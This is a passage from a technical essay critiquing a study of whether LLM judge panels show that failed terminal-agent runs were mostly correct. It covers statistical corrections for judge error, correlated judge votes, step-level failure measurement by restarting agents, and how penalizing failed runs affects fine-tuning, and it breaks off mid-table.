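The first row hardly changes the published figure because the judges wrongly accept about as many runs as they wrongly reject, roughly 10 each. With the same error rates, they would accept too many runs from a weaker agent and too few from a stronger one.

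The intervals widen as specificity falls because the formula divides by Youden's J, a measure of judge quality equal to sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts completed and uncompleted runs at the same rate. When J is small, a slight error in the measured specificity produces a large error in the result.

If the Terminal-World panel is better than chance, it accepts uncompleted runs less often than it accepts runs overall. Its observed acceptance rate therefore implies a specificity of at least 32%, apart from sampling error, which is higher than that of the majority vote in Jain and colleagues' study.

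Error rates from other studies do not settle how many runs the agent completed. If GPT-4.1 had the same error rates on Terminal-World as on the website and desktop runs described earlier (90% sensitivity and 64% specificity), its 66.0% completion figure would be corrected to about 56%. If the panel had the error rates of the much stricter Universal Verifier on the set of 106 web runs, the majority figure would imply that the agent completed about 98% of the 300 runs.

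*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows why it is risky to use a judge's error rates measured on other answers. When Mistral Large marked answers to biology questions, its J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Using one set of error rates for both models could reverse a comparison between them, with high apparent confidence.

Cheng and colleagues' human checks on the table questions cannot supply the relevant specificity either, because they covered short answers by other agents. That specificity is how often the judges reject an uncompleted run by DeepSeek-V3.2 that the verifier also failed.

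### What 100 human labels would add

Cheng and colleagues could measure that specificity by drawing 100 more failed runs at random and giving them to the same four judges with the same prompt and tie rule. People would then check the final files, and comparing their verdicts with the judges' majority votes would give the vote's sensitivity and specificity.

Another, simpler correction is called prediction-powered inference. If the judges accepted 68 of the 100 labeled runs but people found that only 58 were completed, the judges' acceptance rate would be 10 points too high. Subtracting 10 points from 67.7% gives about 58%.

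In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that this method is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples when the labeled items are drawn at random from the same population. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judges' verdicts more weight when they predict the human labels better.

For judges with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.7, the formulas in that paper imply a margin of error of about 13 points for Rogan–Gladen and 8 for PPI++. The 100 human labels alone would give about 10. Adding the judges' 300 extra verdicts would therefore improve precision only a little with PPI++ and would reduce it with Rogan–Gladen.

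Lee and colleagues found something similar with real data. They tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. A Rogan–Gladen correction did not beat using the human labels alone for any of the seven judges, though it did for GPT-4.1-mini on an easier benchmark.

Rogan–Gladen still has an advantage when the labeled runs are not a random sample. If researchers deliberately collected equal numbers of completed and uncompleted runs for the labeled set, prediction-powered inference would be biased unless the 300 runs had the same mix. Rogan–Gladen would remain valid if the judges' sensitivity and specificity were the same in both sets.

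None of these methods requires unbiased judges. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) illustrates this with a judge that favors longer answers. The labeled sample shows how the judge errs, and the correction can account for those errors if the sample is random and the human labels are good. Good labels may be hard to get for agent runs, since the two groups of people in the audit of computer-use agents often disagreed about the difficult runs.

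A researcher may only want to know whether the agent completed more than half of the failed runs. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a method for this kind of question. The method estimates the judge's error rates from the labeled items and uses them to adjust a statistical test on the unlabeled items.

A simple correction would also be sensible with only 100 labels, because four yes-or-no judges can produce 16 patterns of votes, which leaves about six labeled runs per pattern. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared methods that estimate every pattern separately with methods that combine the votes into a simpler score. The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of 20 combinations of benchmark and label budget.

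### Condorcet's theorem

The usual reason for taking a majority vote is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions:

- The voters choose between two options, one of which is correct.
- Each voter has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half.
- The voters decide independently.
- The number of voters is odd.

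Under these conditions, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the panel grows. If each judge is right 80% of the time, the majority vote is right 89.6% of the time with three judges and 98% with nine.

Adding a fourth judge to a panel of three doesn't improve its accuracy if a coin toss decides the ties. Four such judges produce a correct majority 81.9% of the time and tie 15.4% of the time. The coin toss settles half of the ties correctly on average, which brings their accuracy to 89.6%, the same as for three.

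The theorem also implies that adding judges makes a majority vote less accurate when each judge is right less than half the time. If each judge recognizes only 40% of failures, three independent judges voting together recognize 35% and nine recognize 27%. This is one way a majority vote can have the low specificity that Jain and colleagues found. A larger panel would therefore make the Terminal-World result less reliable if most judges tended to accept uncompleted runs.

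### Nine judges with about two effective votes

The independence condition is the hardest to meet. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on natural language inference, which is deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The main test used 1,000 sentence pairs and, for each pair, counted the answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators as correct.

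For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated φ, the correlation between their errors. It is 1 if two judges make mistakes on exactly the same items and 0 if their mistakes are unrelated. The average φ was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics then converts k judges into an effective number of independent votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, only 0.2 points more than the best single judge, at 71.8%. Kohli also simulated a panel whose judges had the same individual error patterns but voted independently at each level of difficulty, and that panel was right on about 94%.

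All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and they were right on 90.9% of these. Unanimous answers from nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

The result held when Kohli changed the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or raised the randomness of the models' answers. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.456. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With one exception, more elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. The exception was an unstable method that closed more of the gap on one dataset but made results worse on another.

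If the errors of Terminal-World's four judges had a correlation (φ) of 0.391, their votes would be worth 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.391), or about 1.8 independent votes. But that φ comes from a language-inference task, and judges of terminal runs may share more or fewer errors. Kohli found a similar correlation, 0.44, when judges chose the better of two chatbot answers, but warns that code review could differ.

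In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models approve or reject items in four tasks with known answers. One task was code review, in which the models had to spot programs that failed an official test. Across the four tasks, open-weight models from different families had average correlations of about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. These correlations are between hidden scores that Li and Hai assume lie behind the votes, so they are not comparable to φ and should not be used in Kohli's formula.

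Li and Hai's model shows how much shared errors could weaken a unanimous vote. Suppose each of four judges accepts 40% of uncompleted runs. If their errors were independent, all four would accept only 2.6% of those runs. With a correlation of 0.6 in the model, all four would accept about 16%.

In Terminal-World, the four judges unanimously accepted at least 160 of the 300 runs. Even if the agent had completed none of the 300, the model would predict only about 47 unanimous acceptances. So if these assumptions are roughly right, many of the unanimous verdicts must be correct. Shared errors could explain nearly all of them only if each judge accepted far more than 40% of uncompleted runs.

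### Correlated votes are not always correlated errors

Terminal-World's kappa of 0.742 cannot replace φ in Kohli's formula, because it measures agreement between votes, not between errors. Four judges who are always right would have a kappa of 1, and using that value as φ would make the formula wrongly count them as one vote.

A panel with a kappa near 0.74 can produce a useful majority vote. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three automated methods classified speakers in recordings of city council meetings. The kappas between pairs of methods ranged from 0.725 to 0.751, almost the same as in Terminal-World. The majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single method. About a quarter of each method's errors were unique to it, so the other two could outvote it in those cases.

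The researchers could show this because they had the correct labels. Terminal-World's judges may have a similar mix of errors, or they may all accept the same false claims by the agent. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses the second possibility for judges that check facts without reference material, and further checks risky "accept" verdicts against evidence. For a terminal run, the equivalent would be opening the output files when all the judges accept.

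The corrections described earlier work even if the judges share their errors, because they treat the majority verdict as a single judge's verdict. If all four judges miss the same faulty date filter, the human label for that run reveals the mistake and lowers the panel's measured specificity. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) used simulations to test a related method based on random human checks. The method's estimates remained valid when the correlation between judges' errors was 0.82, and when all the judges failed together on about 8% of the items.

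### The case for using a panel

Panels can still be better than a single judge. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models at judging answers to factual questions, with a correct answer for reference. The table shows each judge's agreement with human verdicts (kappa) on three sets of questions.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
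|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three smaller models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost less than a seventh as much. But part of its lead on Natural Questions came from GPT-4's prompt. When Verga and colleagues told GPT-4 not to overthink, its kappa rose from 0.627 to 0.725.

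Verga and colleagues found that a panel also reduces the effect of a judge that favors its own answers. This bias is unlikely to explain the Terminal-World result, because DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the runs and none of the four judges is a DeepSeek model.

Kohli replies that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge, and that the best judge is a harder test. In Kohli's experiments, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points on three of four datasets and was about level with it on the fourth. Kohli's description of the earlier study is not quite accurate, because Verga and colleagues' panel beat all of its members on two of the three sets. On the third, Claude 3 Haiku by itself did slightly better than the panel.

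Both results are possible, because a vote helps when the judges make different mistakes and hurts when weaker judges outvote the best one. Kohli acknowledges that a researcher needs correct labels to know which judge is best. Cheng and colleagues had none for the 300 runs, so a panel was a reasonable choice.

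## Whether a failed run consists mostly of correct steps

Even if all 203 majority verdicts were right, they would show only that the agent completed those tasks. Cheng and colleagues infer that most of the steps were correct by assuming that a judge would not call a run completed if most of its intermediate steps were wrong. Several studies of individual steps are relevant to that assumption, but they define a correct step in different ways, and whether a failed run consists mostly of correct steps depends on the definition.

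### Three meanings of "correct"

A step can be correct in at least three senses:

- Locally valid: the step was reasonable given what the agent had seen and believed at that point.
- Harmless: the step did not lower the agent's chance of completing the task.
- Useful: a correct result would draw on what the step produced or found.

A careful reader can judge from the transcript whether a step is locally valid. Judging whether the step is harmless requires estimating the agent's chances of success before and after it. The prefix value is the probability that the agent would succeed if restarted from a given point in its own run. If the prefix value is 0.75 before a step and 0.10 after it, the drop at that step is 0.65.

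The table gives invented prefix values for versions B and C of the revenue task. Steps that are not listed leave the value unchanged.

| Point in the run | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| After step 3, the choice of column | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| After step 7, the date filter | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| After step 9, the comparison of totals | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After step 12, the declaration | 0 | 0 |

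In version B, the value rises at step 3 because the agent could have chosen the wrong column but did not. It falls sharply at step 7, where the filter drops the last day of the year. A locally valid step can also do harm. Comparing the totals at step 9 is sensible, but it lowers the value in both versions because the totals match and the agent becomes less likely to look for a mistake.

Judging the steps by their usefulness gives yet another result. Someone repairing version B could keep the working table from the first six steps and redo the rest. In version C, they could keep only the first two steps, because the working table holds the wrong column.

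| Steps out of 12 that are | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|
| Locally valid | 11 | 11 |
| Harmless | 9 | 9 |
| Useful | 6 | 2 |

Version C is mostly correct in the first two senses but mostly wrong in the third. Cheng and colleagues call most of a failed run "semantically correct", which could mean correct in any of these senses.

### Completed runs with wrong steps, and failed runs with few

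A small change to version C produces a completed run that consists mostly of wasted work. Suppose the agent prints the file at step 11, notices that one region's total is higher than the amount its customers paid, and corrects the column. It then reruns the whole calculation in a single script at step 12 and declares the task complete at step 13. The verdict "completed" is right, but nine of the 13 steps contributed nothing to the final file.

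*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found that agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. In 92% of successful runs, the agent responded to at least one error signal while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of failed runs. In some failed runs, the agent made a series of plausible repairs that were all aimed at the wrong cause.

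Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, set a higher bar for calling a step wrong. They studied 2,518 runs on software engineering, terminal and science tasks. A step counts as an error only if it meets three conditions:

- The agent commits to a thought or action, beyond merely reading something.
- The step is wrong on the evidence available at the time.
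- It leads away from any path that could still solve the task.

By this standard, 23% of solved terminal runs and 44% of solved software engineering runs contained a mistake. About three quarters of the solved terminal runs therefore have no labeled mistake, so Cheng and colleagues' assumption is usually safe in this sense, but not always.

Failed runs also do well by this standard. Of the 1,367 failed runs, 588 (43%) had no single labeled mistake. Rahman and colleagues describe these as diffuse failures, in which weak decisions add up though none is decisive. Some of these runs may instead have succeeded and been wrongly marked as failures, since the benchmarks' own checks determined which runs had failed.

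Terminal runs with at least one mistake had an average of 7.5 wrong steps. Such runs average about 35 steps in the benchmark that Rahman and colleagues built from their collection, which suggests that a little over a fifth of the steps were wrong. This estimate is rough because the benchmark contains only some of the runs. But it is the most direct support for Cheng and colleagues' strong conclusion, because it uses labeled steps rather than verdicts on whether runs completed their tasks.

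But the definition makes a high score easy to get, because reading a file cannot count as an error, even when it is pointless. In version D, most or all of the nine steps before the copying would pass.

The labels also show that a run can return to correct steps without recovering. In terminal runs, the next step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one. At that rate, a string of wrong steps lasts about 2.4 steps on average. Yet agents solved only 19% of the terminal tasks on which they had made a mistake, and the last step was correct by itself in about 84% of failed software engineering and terminal runs. Version C has the same pattern, with one bad choice followed by competent work on the wrong column.

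*CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring usefulness. It divides the steps of coding and terminal runs into correct changes to the files or environment, useful exploration, and ineffective steps. The figures below for useful exploration are what remains after subtracting the other two categories.

| Type of step | Solved runs | Unsolved runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct change | 30% | 21% |
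| Useful exploration | 48% | 39% |
| Ineffective | 22% | 40% |

About 60% of the steps in unsolved runs were useful, compared with 78% in solved runs. Most of a typical failed run is therefore correct in this sense, but not the vast majority. The true share may be lower, because Li and colleagues excluded runs that timed out, which probably contain more wasted steps than most runs. The shares also rely on their automatic tracing tool, which matched human labels of wrong steps with an F1 of at most 48%. Rahman and colleagues reused some of Li and colleagues' runs, so the two studies are not independent.

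If these figures are roughly right, learning that a run was completed raises the expected share of useful steps from 60% to 78%. That is a real difference, but individual runs vary widely. Every model Li and colleagues tested had some runs in which fewer than half of the actions advanced the goal.

A judge can be wrong about whether an agent completed its task and still be right that most of the steps were sensible. In *TerminalWorld*, a separate benchmark, agents followed a reasonable workflow in 66.4% of failed runs but got an important detail wrong. One agent wrote a network policy in Kubernetes syntax when the task required the similar syntax of Calico, a networking tool that runs on Kubernetes. The resulting policy behaved differently. Another agent ran `make -f Makefile-v5`, which looks for a separate build file, when the task needed `make build-v5`.

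That 66.4% is almost the same as *TerminalWorld*'s 67.7%. Cheng and colleagues take the judges' verdicts as evidence that the failure labels are misleading, whereas *TerminalWorld* concludes that its tests were right to reject the near misses. If many of the 203 runs are like the Calico run, the agent did not complete those tasks, but most of its steps were locally valid.

### Restarting an agent in the middle of its run

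All these figures depend on someone's judgment of the steps. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured the agent's chance of success directly by restarting it from different points in its own failed runs.

They used 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and a simple coding agent running the model Qwen3.6-27B, with a limit of 100 steps. The agent attempted each task eight times. For the failed runs they selected, Shen and colleagues then did the following:

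1. They started a fresh copy of the environment and reran the recorded commands in order. After each one, they compared the output and the changed files with the record, and they dropped the run if anything important differed.
2. They saved a snapshot of the environment every five steps up to step 50, and every ten steps after that.
3. They restarted the agent eight times from each snapshot, with the messages it had seen up to that point and only the steps it had left. The benchmark's official tests determined whether each continuation succeeded.
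4. Where the success rate fell by at least 25 percentage points between snapshots, they tested points in between to narrow down the drop.
5. They increased the number of continuations to 32 on each side of the largest drop they had narrowed down, to reduce the effect of chance.

The replay worked for 70 of 94 runs. Most of the others printed values that change every time, such as random tokens. The final study covers 47 failed runs and 15,576 continuations, or about 331 per run.

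Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest drop in the chance of success the decisive step. Their point of no return is the earliest step from which the upper confidence limit on that chance stays at 15% or less. That name is slightly too strong, since an agent past that point may still have a small chance of succeeding.

They repeated the experiment with a weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B:

| | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-9B |
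|---|---|---|
| Original runs that succeeded | 68% | 34% |
| Failed runs studied | 47 | 60 |
| Continuations | 15,576 | 20,720 |
| Median position of the largest drop | 28% of the run | 27% of the run |
| Runs with at least half of the loss at one step | 17 | 20 |
| Runs with the loss spread over more steps | 30 | 40 |

The 17 concentrated failures fit Cheng and colleagues' description of a small number of critical steps. The 30 spread-out failures fit it less well because several decisions reduced the agent's chance of success, and correcting any one of them would have restored only part of that chance.

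### How much of a run comes after the loss

In 26 of the 47 failed runs, the agent's chance of success stayed within 10% of its starting level until the largest drop. Training an agent to avoid the steps before that drop would teach it to avoid steps from which it could still have succeeded.

But the largest drop usually came early, so the harmless beginning was often short. The point of no return came a median of six steps after the drop, with medians of two steps in the concentrated failures and 13 in the others. In a quarter of the runs, the gap was about 30 steps or more. In Shen and colleagues' data for individual runs, the point of no return came at a median of 48% of the way through the run, and about 45% of all steps in the 47 runs came after it.

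Those later steps may be locally valid, like the careful work after the wrong choice of column in version C. They are also harmless in the technical sense, since the agent had almost no chance of success left to lose, but neither fact makes them useful.

An extreme example is one of the matplotlib runs, in which the agent had to fix a spacing bug in the Python plotting library. At step 5 it read the code for the relevant class, and 9 of 32 continuations from there succeeded. At step 6 it decided that another class must control the spacing and searched for that one instead. None of the 32 continuations from there succeeded, and in the original run the agent continued for another 51 steps. The command at step 6 was an ordinary file search that changed nothing, so someone reading only the commands would have no reason to call it wrong.

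This was typical. Of the decisive steps, 81% only read something and 6% edited a file, and in 35 of the 47 runs the decisive step came no later than the agent's first edit. Shen and colleagues suggest that the harm often comes from how the agent interprets what it has read. Under Rahman and colleagues' rule, merely reading something is not an error, so an annotator could easily miss these steps, but could still count the accompanying thought as an error.

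In a run on the sympy library, the chance of success instead fell gradually from 6 in 8 after step 5, declining over the next 20 or so steps while the agent pursued a mistaken idea about which function caused the bug. The run passed the point of no return at step 28, but it would be hard to identify a single wrong step or to say that the first 27 were correct.

The position of the decisive step is uncertain even after hundreds of continuations. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the measured curves, it found the exact step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. Their estimate of the point of no return is more reliable because they kept sampling until its confidence limit was low enough.

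The selection of tasks matters more for Terminal-World. Shen and colleagues studied only failures on tasks the agent solved two to six times in eight attempts, which left 21 of the 150 tasks. This suits their purpose, because a prefix value cannot fall much if it starts near zero. But it leaves out most failures, since about 280 of the agent's 380 failed runs were on tasks it solved once or never. On those tasks, nearly every step counts as harmless in the technical sense, even if the agent never had a workable idea.

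Terminal-World's 300 runs came from a random sample of all failures, so they probably include failures on tasks the agent can solve and on tasks it can't. The 28% and 48% figures apply only to tasks the agent can solve.

The prefix value also depends on the number of steps left. When Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with the full 100 steps after each restart, the largest drop moved later in four of ten runs. For the weaker model, it moved later in all ten, and 58% of that model's continuations ran out of steps. The weaker model's results still support the general pattern, but they are less useful for identifying bad decisions, because running short of steps accounts for part of the loss.

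### What judges do when asked for the failing step

Shen and colleagues also gave their 47 failed runs, along with 10 successful ones, to four OpenAI models. Using Rahman and colleagues' prompt, they instructed each model to identify the earliest error or answer that there was none. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer on 52 of the 57 runs, so Shen and colleagues treat them as near-duplicates. Among the other pairs, GPT-5.5 and o3 agreed most often, but they gave the same answer on only 21 of the 57 runs, including those in which both found no error.

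The judges' answers also had little to do with where the agent lost its chance:

| Position of the judges' 162 labels | Labels |
|---|---|
| Before the largest drop | 67 |
| At the largest drop | 7 |
| After it, up to the point of no return | 45 |
| After the point of no return | 43 |

For 66% of the labels, the measured chance of success did not fall at the labeled step. Part of this could be noise, because many of the estimates use 16 continuations before the step and 16 after it. If a step really lowered the chance from 50% to 40%, a test of that size would show no drop about a third of the time. Noise is less likely to explain why only 9 of the 162 labels were on steps where the measured chance dropped by 20 points or more.

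A judge can also be right to label a step locally invalid when the step does not lower the agent's chance of success. For example, the agent may write a faulty line of code that it almost always notices and fixes, or make a new mistake when the task is already certain to fail. The prefix value measures harm to this particular agent's chances, so it can show that a judge failed to find the cause of a failure, but not that the step the judge chose was sound.

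The judges' verdicts on successful runs are harder to defend. The two GPT-6 models each reported an error in 8 of the 10, GPT-5.5 in 4, and o3 in 3. The prompt defines an error as something that directly contributes to a wrong outcome or prevents a correct solution, so a run that solved its task should seldom contain one, even though agents in successful runs do make mistakes and repair them.

Shen and colleagues also had two more careful readers, a person and Claude Opus 5.5, label 30 of the failed runs and all 10 successful ones without knowing which had succeeded. The person found a mistake in only one successful run, and Claude found none. But when Shen and colleagues tested 10 of the person's labels and 12 of Claude's, the chance of success did not fall at 5 of the person's and 9 of Claude's.

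Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, treat a human judgment of the first mistake as the correct answer. Two annotators located the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two, measured by kappa, was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one was. Among runs with a mistake, the best language-model judge picked the human-labeled step in 26.8% of the software engineering runs and 32.3% of the terminal runs.

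As with Terminal-World's judges, high agreement between the annotators does not show that the agent lost its chance to succeed at the step they chose. The annotators may also have influenced each other indirectly. In the interface for the science tasks, they saw the correct answer and a language model's suggested labels, though they were told to check every step themselves.

Some disagreement arises because the question of which step caused a failure is ambiguous. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates the step at which an error enters a run from the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. In version C, the error enters at step 3, but an annotator could reasonably choose step 9, where comparing the totals with the amounts customers paid would have exposed it. Rosset and colleagues compared their judge with human labels in three settings. In all three, they found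 lower agreement on process than on outcome, which they attribute to process being more subjective to judge.

*My FAULT* (2026) used a language-model judge as a standard for its training method. The step the method penalized most heavily matched the judge's choice in 82 of 300 failed runs. Shen and colleagues' judges located the loss poorly, so a higher match rate would not necessarily mean a better method.

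Shen and colleagues used their measured curves to estimate how abandoning a run and starting again would affect the agent's success rate. Restarting where a fresh attempt had clearly better odds than continuing raised the expected rate from 44% to 57%. Restarting at a judge's label lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points, because the labels often came too late in failed runs and restarting there would also have interrupted successful ones. In 240 real restarts at the measured points, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued.

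Human labels can still help train a model to choose among runs. Rahman and colleagues used theirs to train Scout, a small model that checks every step of a run. When Scout chose among several attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, the success rate was 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. A model can learn from such labels which runs look sound without learning the exact step where the others went wrong.

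Rahman and colleagues also tested Gemini-3-Flash, one of Terminal-World's judges, on finding the first mistake in terminal runs. It reported a mistake in 93% of the runs that contained one, but its published precision implies that it also reported one in about 105 of the 180 runs with no labeled mistake (58%). In Terminal-World, the same model judged that the agent had completed the task in 70.3% of the failed runs. These figures are not directly comparable because the runs and prompts differ, but they suggest that a model can be lenient about whether a task was completed and strict about individual steps. If so, its acceptance of a run is weak evidence of how it would judge the steps.

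### Measuring the steps of Terminal-World's runs

Some researchers test whether a step is useful by deleting it and replaying the rest. *TrajEvolve* (2026) does this with simulated household tasks. In one successful run, an agent that had to put a clean knife on a side table first opened two unrelated drawers. The agent could complete the task without the four steps this took, so the method marks them as redundant. Without its visit to the countertop, the agent could not pick up the knife, clean it or put it down.

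The method does not work for failed runs, because they have no success to preserve. It would also understate the value of terminal commands that read data. In the revenue task, for example, the agent needed to see the printed orders to write its later commands, but those recorded commands would still run in a replay that left out the printing command.

Repeated restarts can be used on failed runs, but they require a reliable verifier, which Terminal-World may not have. In version A, every continuation that wrote the correct figures in the layout of the sample file would fail the same faulty test. The prefix value would be near zero from the first step, as it would be for a task beyond the agent's ability. Before restarting any of the 300 runs, researchers would have to repair the tests or have people check the continuations' output.

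## What failed runs teach a model in training

Cheng and colleagues conclude that penalizing failed runs works worse than leaving them out because the penalty also punishes correct steps. That explanation could be wrong even if most steps in a failed run are correct, because a penalty can damage a model in other ways. A run full of mistakes can also be useful training data.

### Four ways to treat a failed run

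Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. For step t of a recorded run, the loss is:

ℓₜ = −log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here aₜ is the agent's action, hₜ is everything in the record before it, and π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability the model gives that action. Reducing ℓₜ makes the action more likely.

Let P be the sum of ℓₜ over all steps of the passed runs, and F the same sum for the failed runs. A developer can train the model to imitate a failed run, leave the run out of training, penalize all of it, or choose a weight wₜ for each step. The weight is 1 to imitate a step, 0 to ignore it (called masking) and −λ to penalize it, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the effect of each treatment on version B of the revenue task, in which the date filter at step 7 omits the last day of the year.

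| Treatment of failed runs | Loss | Steps 1–6 | Step 7 | Steps 8–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate | P + F | More likely | More likely | More likely |
| Drop | P | No direct effect | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Penalize all of it | P − λF | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely |
| Mask the wrong step | P + Σwₜℓₜ, with w₇ = 0 | More likely | No direct effect | More likely |
| Penalize only the wrong step | P + Σwₜℓₜ, with w₇ = −λ | More likely | Less likely | More likely |

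A masked step stays in the record that the model reads. If a developer masks step 7, the model still learns to add up the incomplete table at step 8 and to declare success at step 12. In version C, masking the choice of column would still train the model on nine steps of careful work with the wrong figures. Masking can teach a model to recover from errors only if the run contains a recovery.

### Terminal-World's ablation

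Cheng and colleagues ran ablations, which are experiments that change one ingredient of a method and measure the difference. They trained models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters on different versions of their data and tested them on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The task counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Training data | Runs | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
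| All runs, imitated | 5.7k | 15.7% (14 tasks) | 21.3% (19 tasks) |
| Reduced set | 2.3k | 12.4% (11 tasks) | 18.0% (16 tasks) |
| Passed runs only | 2.3k | 10.1% (9 tasks) | 15.7% (14 tasks) |
| All runs, with failures penalized | 5.7k | 9.0% (8 tasks) | 14.6% (13 tasks) |

The argument about penalties depends on the last two rows, which differ by one task at each size, including when the models get three attempts. A difference this small could easily be chance. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, found that training the same model with a different random seed can change its average score by 1.1 points, equal to one task on Terminal-Bench. Two rounds of attempts by a single trained model differed by up to 4.8 points, even on a benchmark of 500 tasks, where chance matters less.

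Keeping failed runs rather than dropping them makes a larger difference, five tasks at each size. A gap of five tasks at one size could still be chance. Suppose the model trained on all runs solved every task the other model did, plus five more. If the two were equally good, all five disagreements would favor the same model about 6% of the time. But the gap appears at both sizes and grows to eight and six tasks with three attempts, so it is probably real.

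Part of this gap comes from the amount of data. Dropping the failed runs cuts the training set from 5.7k runs to 2.3k, and training on the reduced set of the same size loses three of the five tasks. Only the other two are due to the absence of failed runs. If the reduced set is a random sample, it contains about 900 passed runs and 1,400 failed ones, and training on it worked slightly better than training on 2,300 passed runs.

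Cheng and colleagues suggest that failed runs cover harder tasks and contain more examples of correcting errors. If the judges' 67.7% is right, it's also possible that most of the "failures" the models imitated were successes. The ablation shows that Terminal-World's failed runs were useful to imitate. That would be surprising if most of their steps were bad, but the ablation can't show what share were correct.

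### Other reasons a penalty could do harm

A negative loss can make training unstable. When a model learns to imitate a token (a word or piece of a word), each update raises the token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, so the updates shrink as the model learns. A negative loss lowers the score in proportion to 1 − p, so the updates grow as the token becomes less likely and never stop by themselves.

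*Let It Flow* (2025), a report on an agent model called ROME, warns that training on many failed runs can shift probability onto useless tokens until the model collapses. Its reinforcement learning method limits this by weakening the penalty on a failed run as the model becomes less likely to produce it. If the model is half as likely, per token, to produce the run as when it first generated it, the penalty halves.

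Penalizing failed runs can also damage the model's basic fluency. Terminal-World's agent must reply in a fixed format at every step, and failed runs use this format as much as passed ones. If λ is 1, about 3,400 failed runs make the format less likely, while 2,300 passed runs make it more likely. This would harm the model even if every command in the failed runs were wrong.

Cheng and colleagues do not give a formula for their negative loss or say how strong it was. This penalty did not ruin the model, since the penalized 8B model solved eight tasks, while Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size without this training, solved two. The penalty may therefore have been weak, or something may have limited it.

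Whole-run penalties can also work well. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, has a model attempt each task several times, then makes the actions in the better runs more likely and those in the worse runs less likely. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO as a baseline. It raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 27.9% to 38.9%, although it penalized failed runs from start to finish whenever other attempts at the same task had passed.

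Training that compares runs of the same task probably avoids discouraging the correct steps in failed runs. Suppose an agent attempts the revenue task eight times, and four of the runs fail because of the date filter. All eight begin by listing the files, so the passed runs reinforce that step about as much as the failed runs discourage it. Most of the remaining effect is on the date filter, where the runs differ. Terminal-World has only one run per task, so no passed run of the same task offsets the penalty on a failed run's correct steps. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is therefore plausible for their own data, but it is not a general reason to avoid penalizing failed runs.

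A test of the explanation could compare a penalty on wrong steps with an equal penalty on correct ones. People would first label the steps in a sample of failed runs. One model would train with a penalty on the steps labeled wrong, and another with the same λ on an equal number of correct steps of similar length. In version B, for example, the first penalty would fall on the date filter and the second on the conversion of dates at step 6. If punishing correct steps causes the harm, the second model should do clearly worse than the first. If instability or damage to the format causes it, the two models should do about equally badly.

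Comparing a penalty on the whole run with a penalty on only the wrong steps would not settle the question. The whole-run penalty covers many more tokens, so it could do more harm simply because it is larger. Any version of the test would also need several training runs and more than 89 tasks to detect a difference of about one point.

### Masking chosen steps

Slinko and colleagues tested masking with 5,000 passed and 5,000 failed runs on coding tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet labeled each step as good, unnecessary or harmful without being told whether the run had passed. Labeling 5,000 runs cost $660. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model on different selections of this data and tested it on SWE-bench Verified.

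| Training data | Tasks solved |
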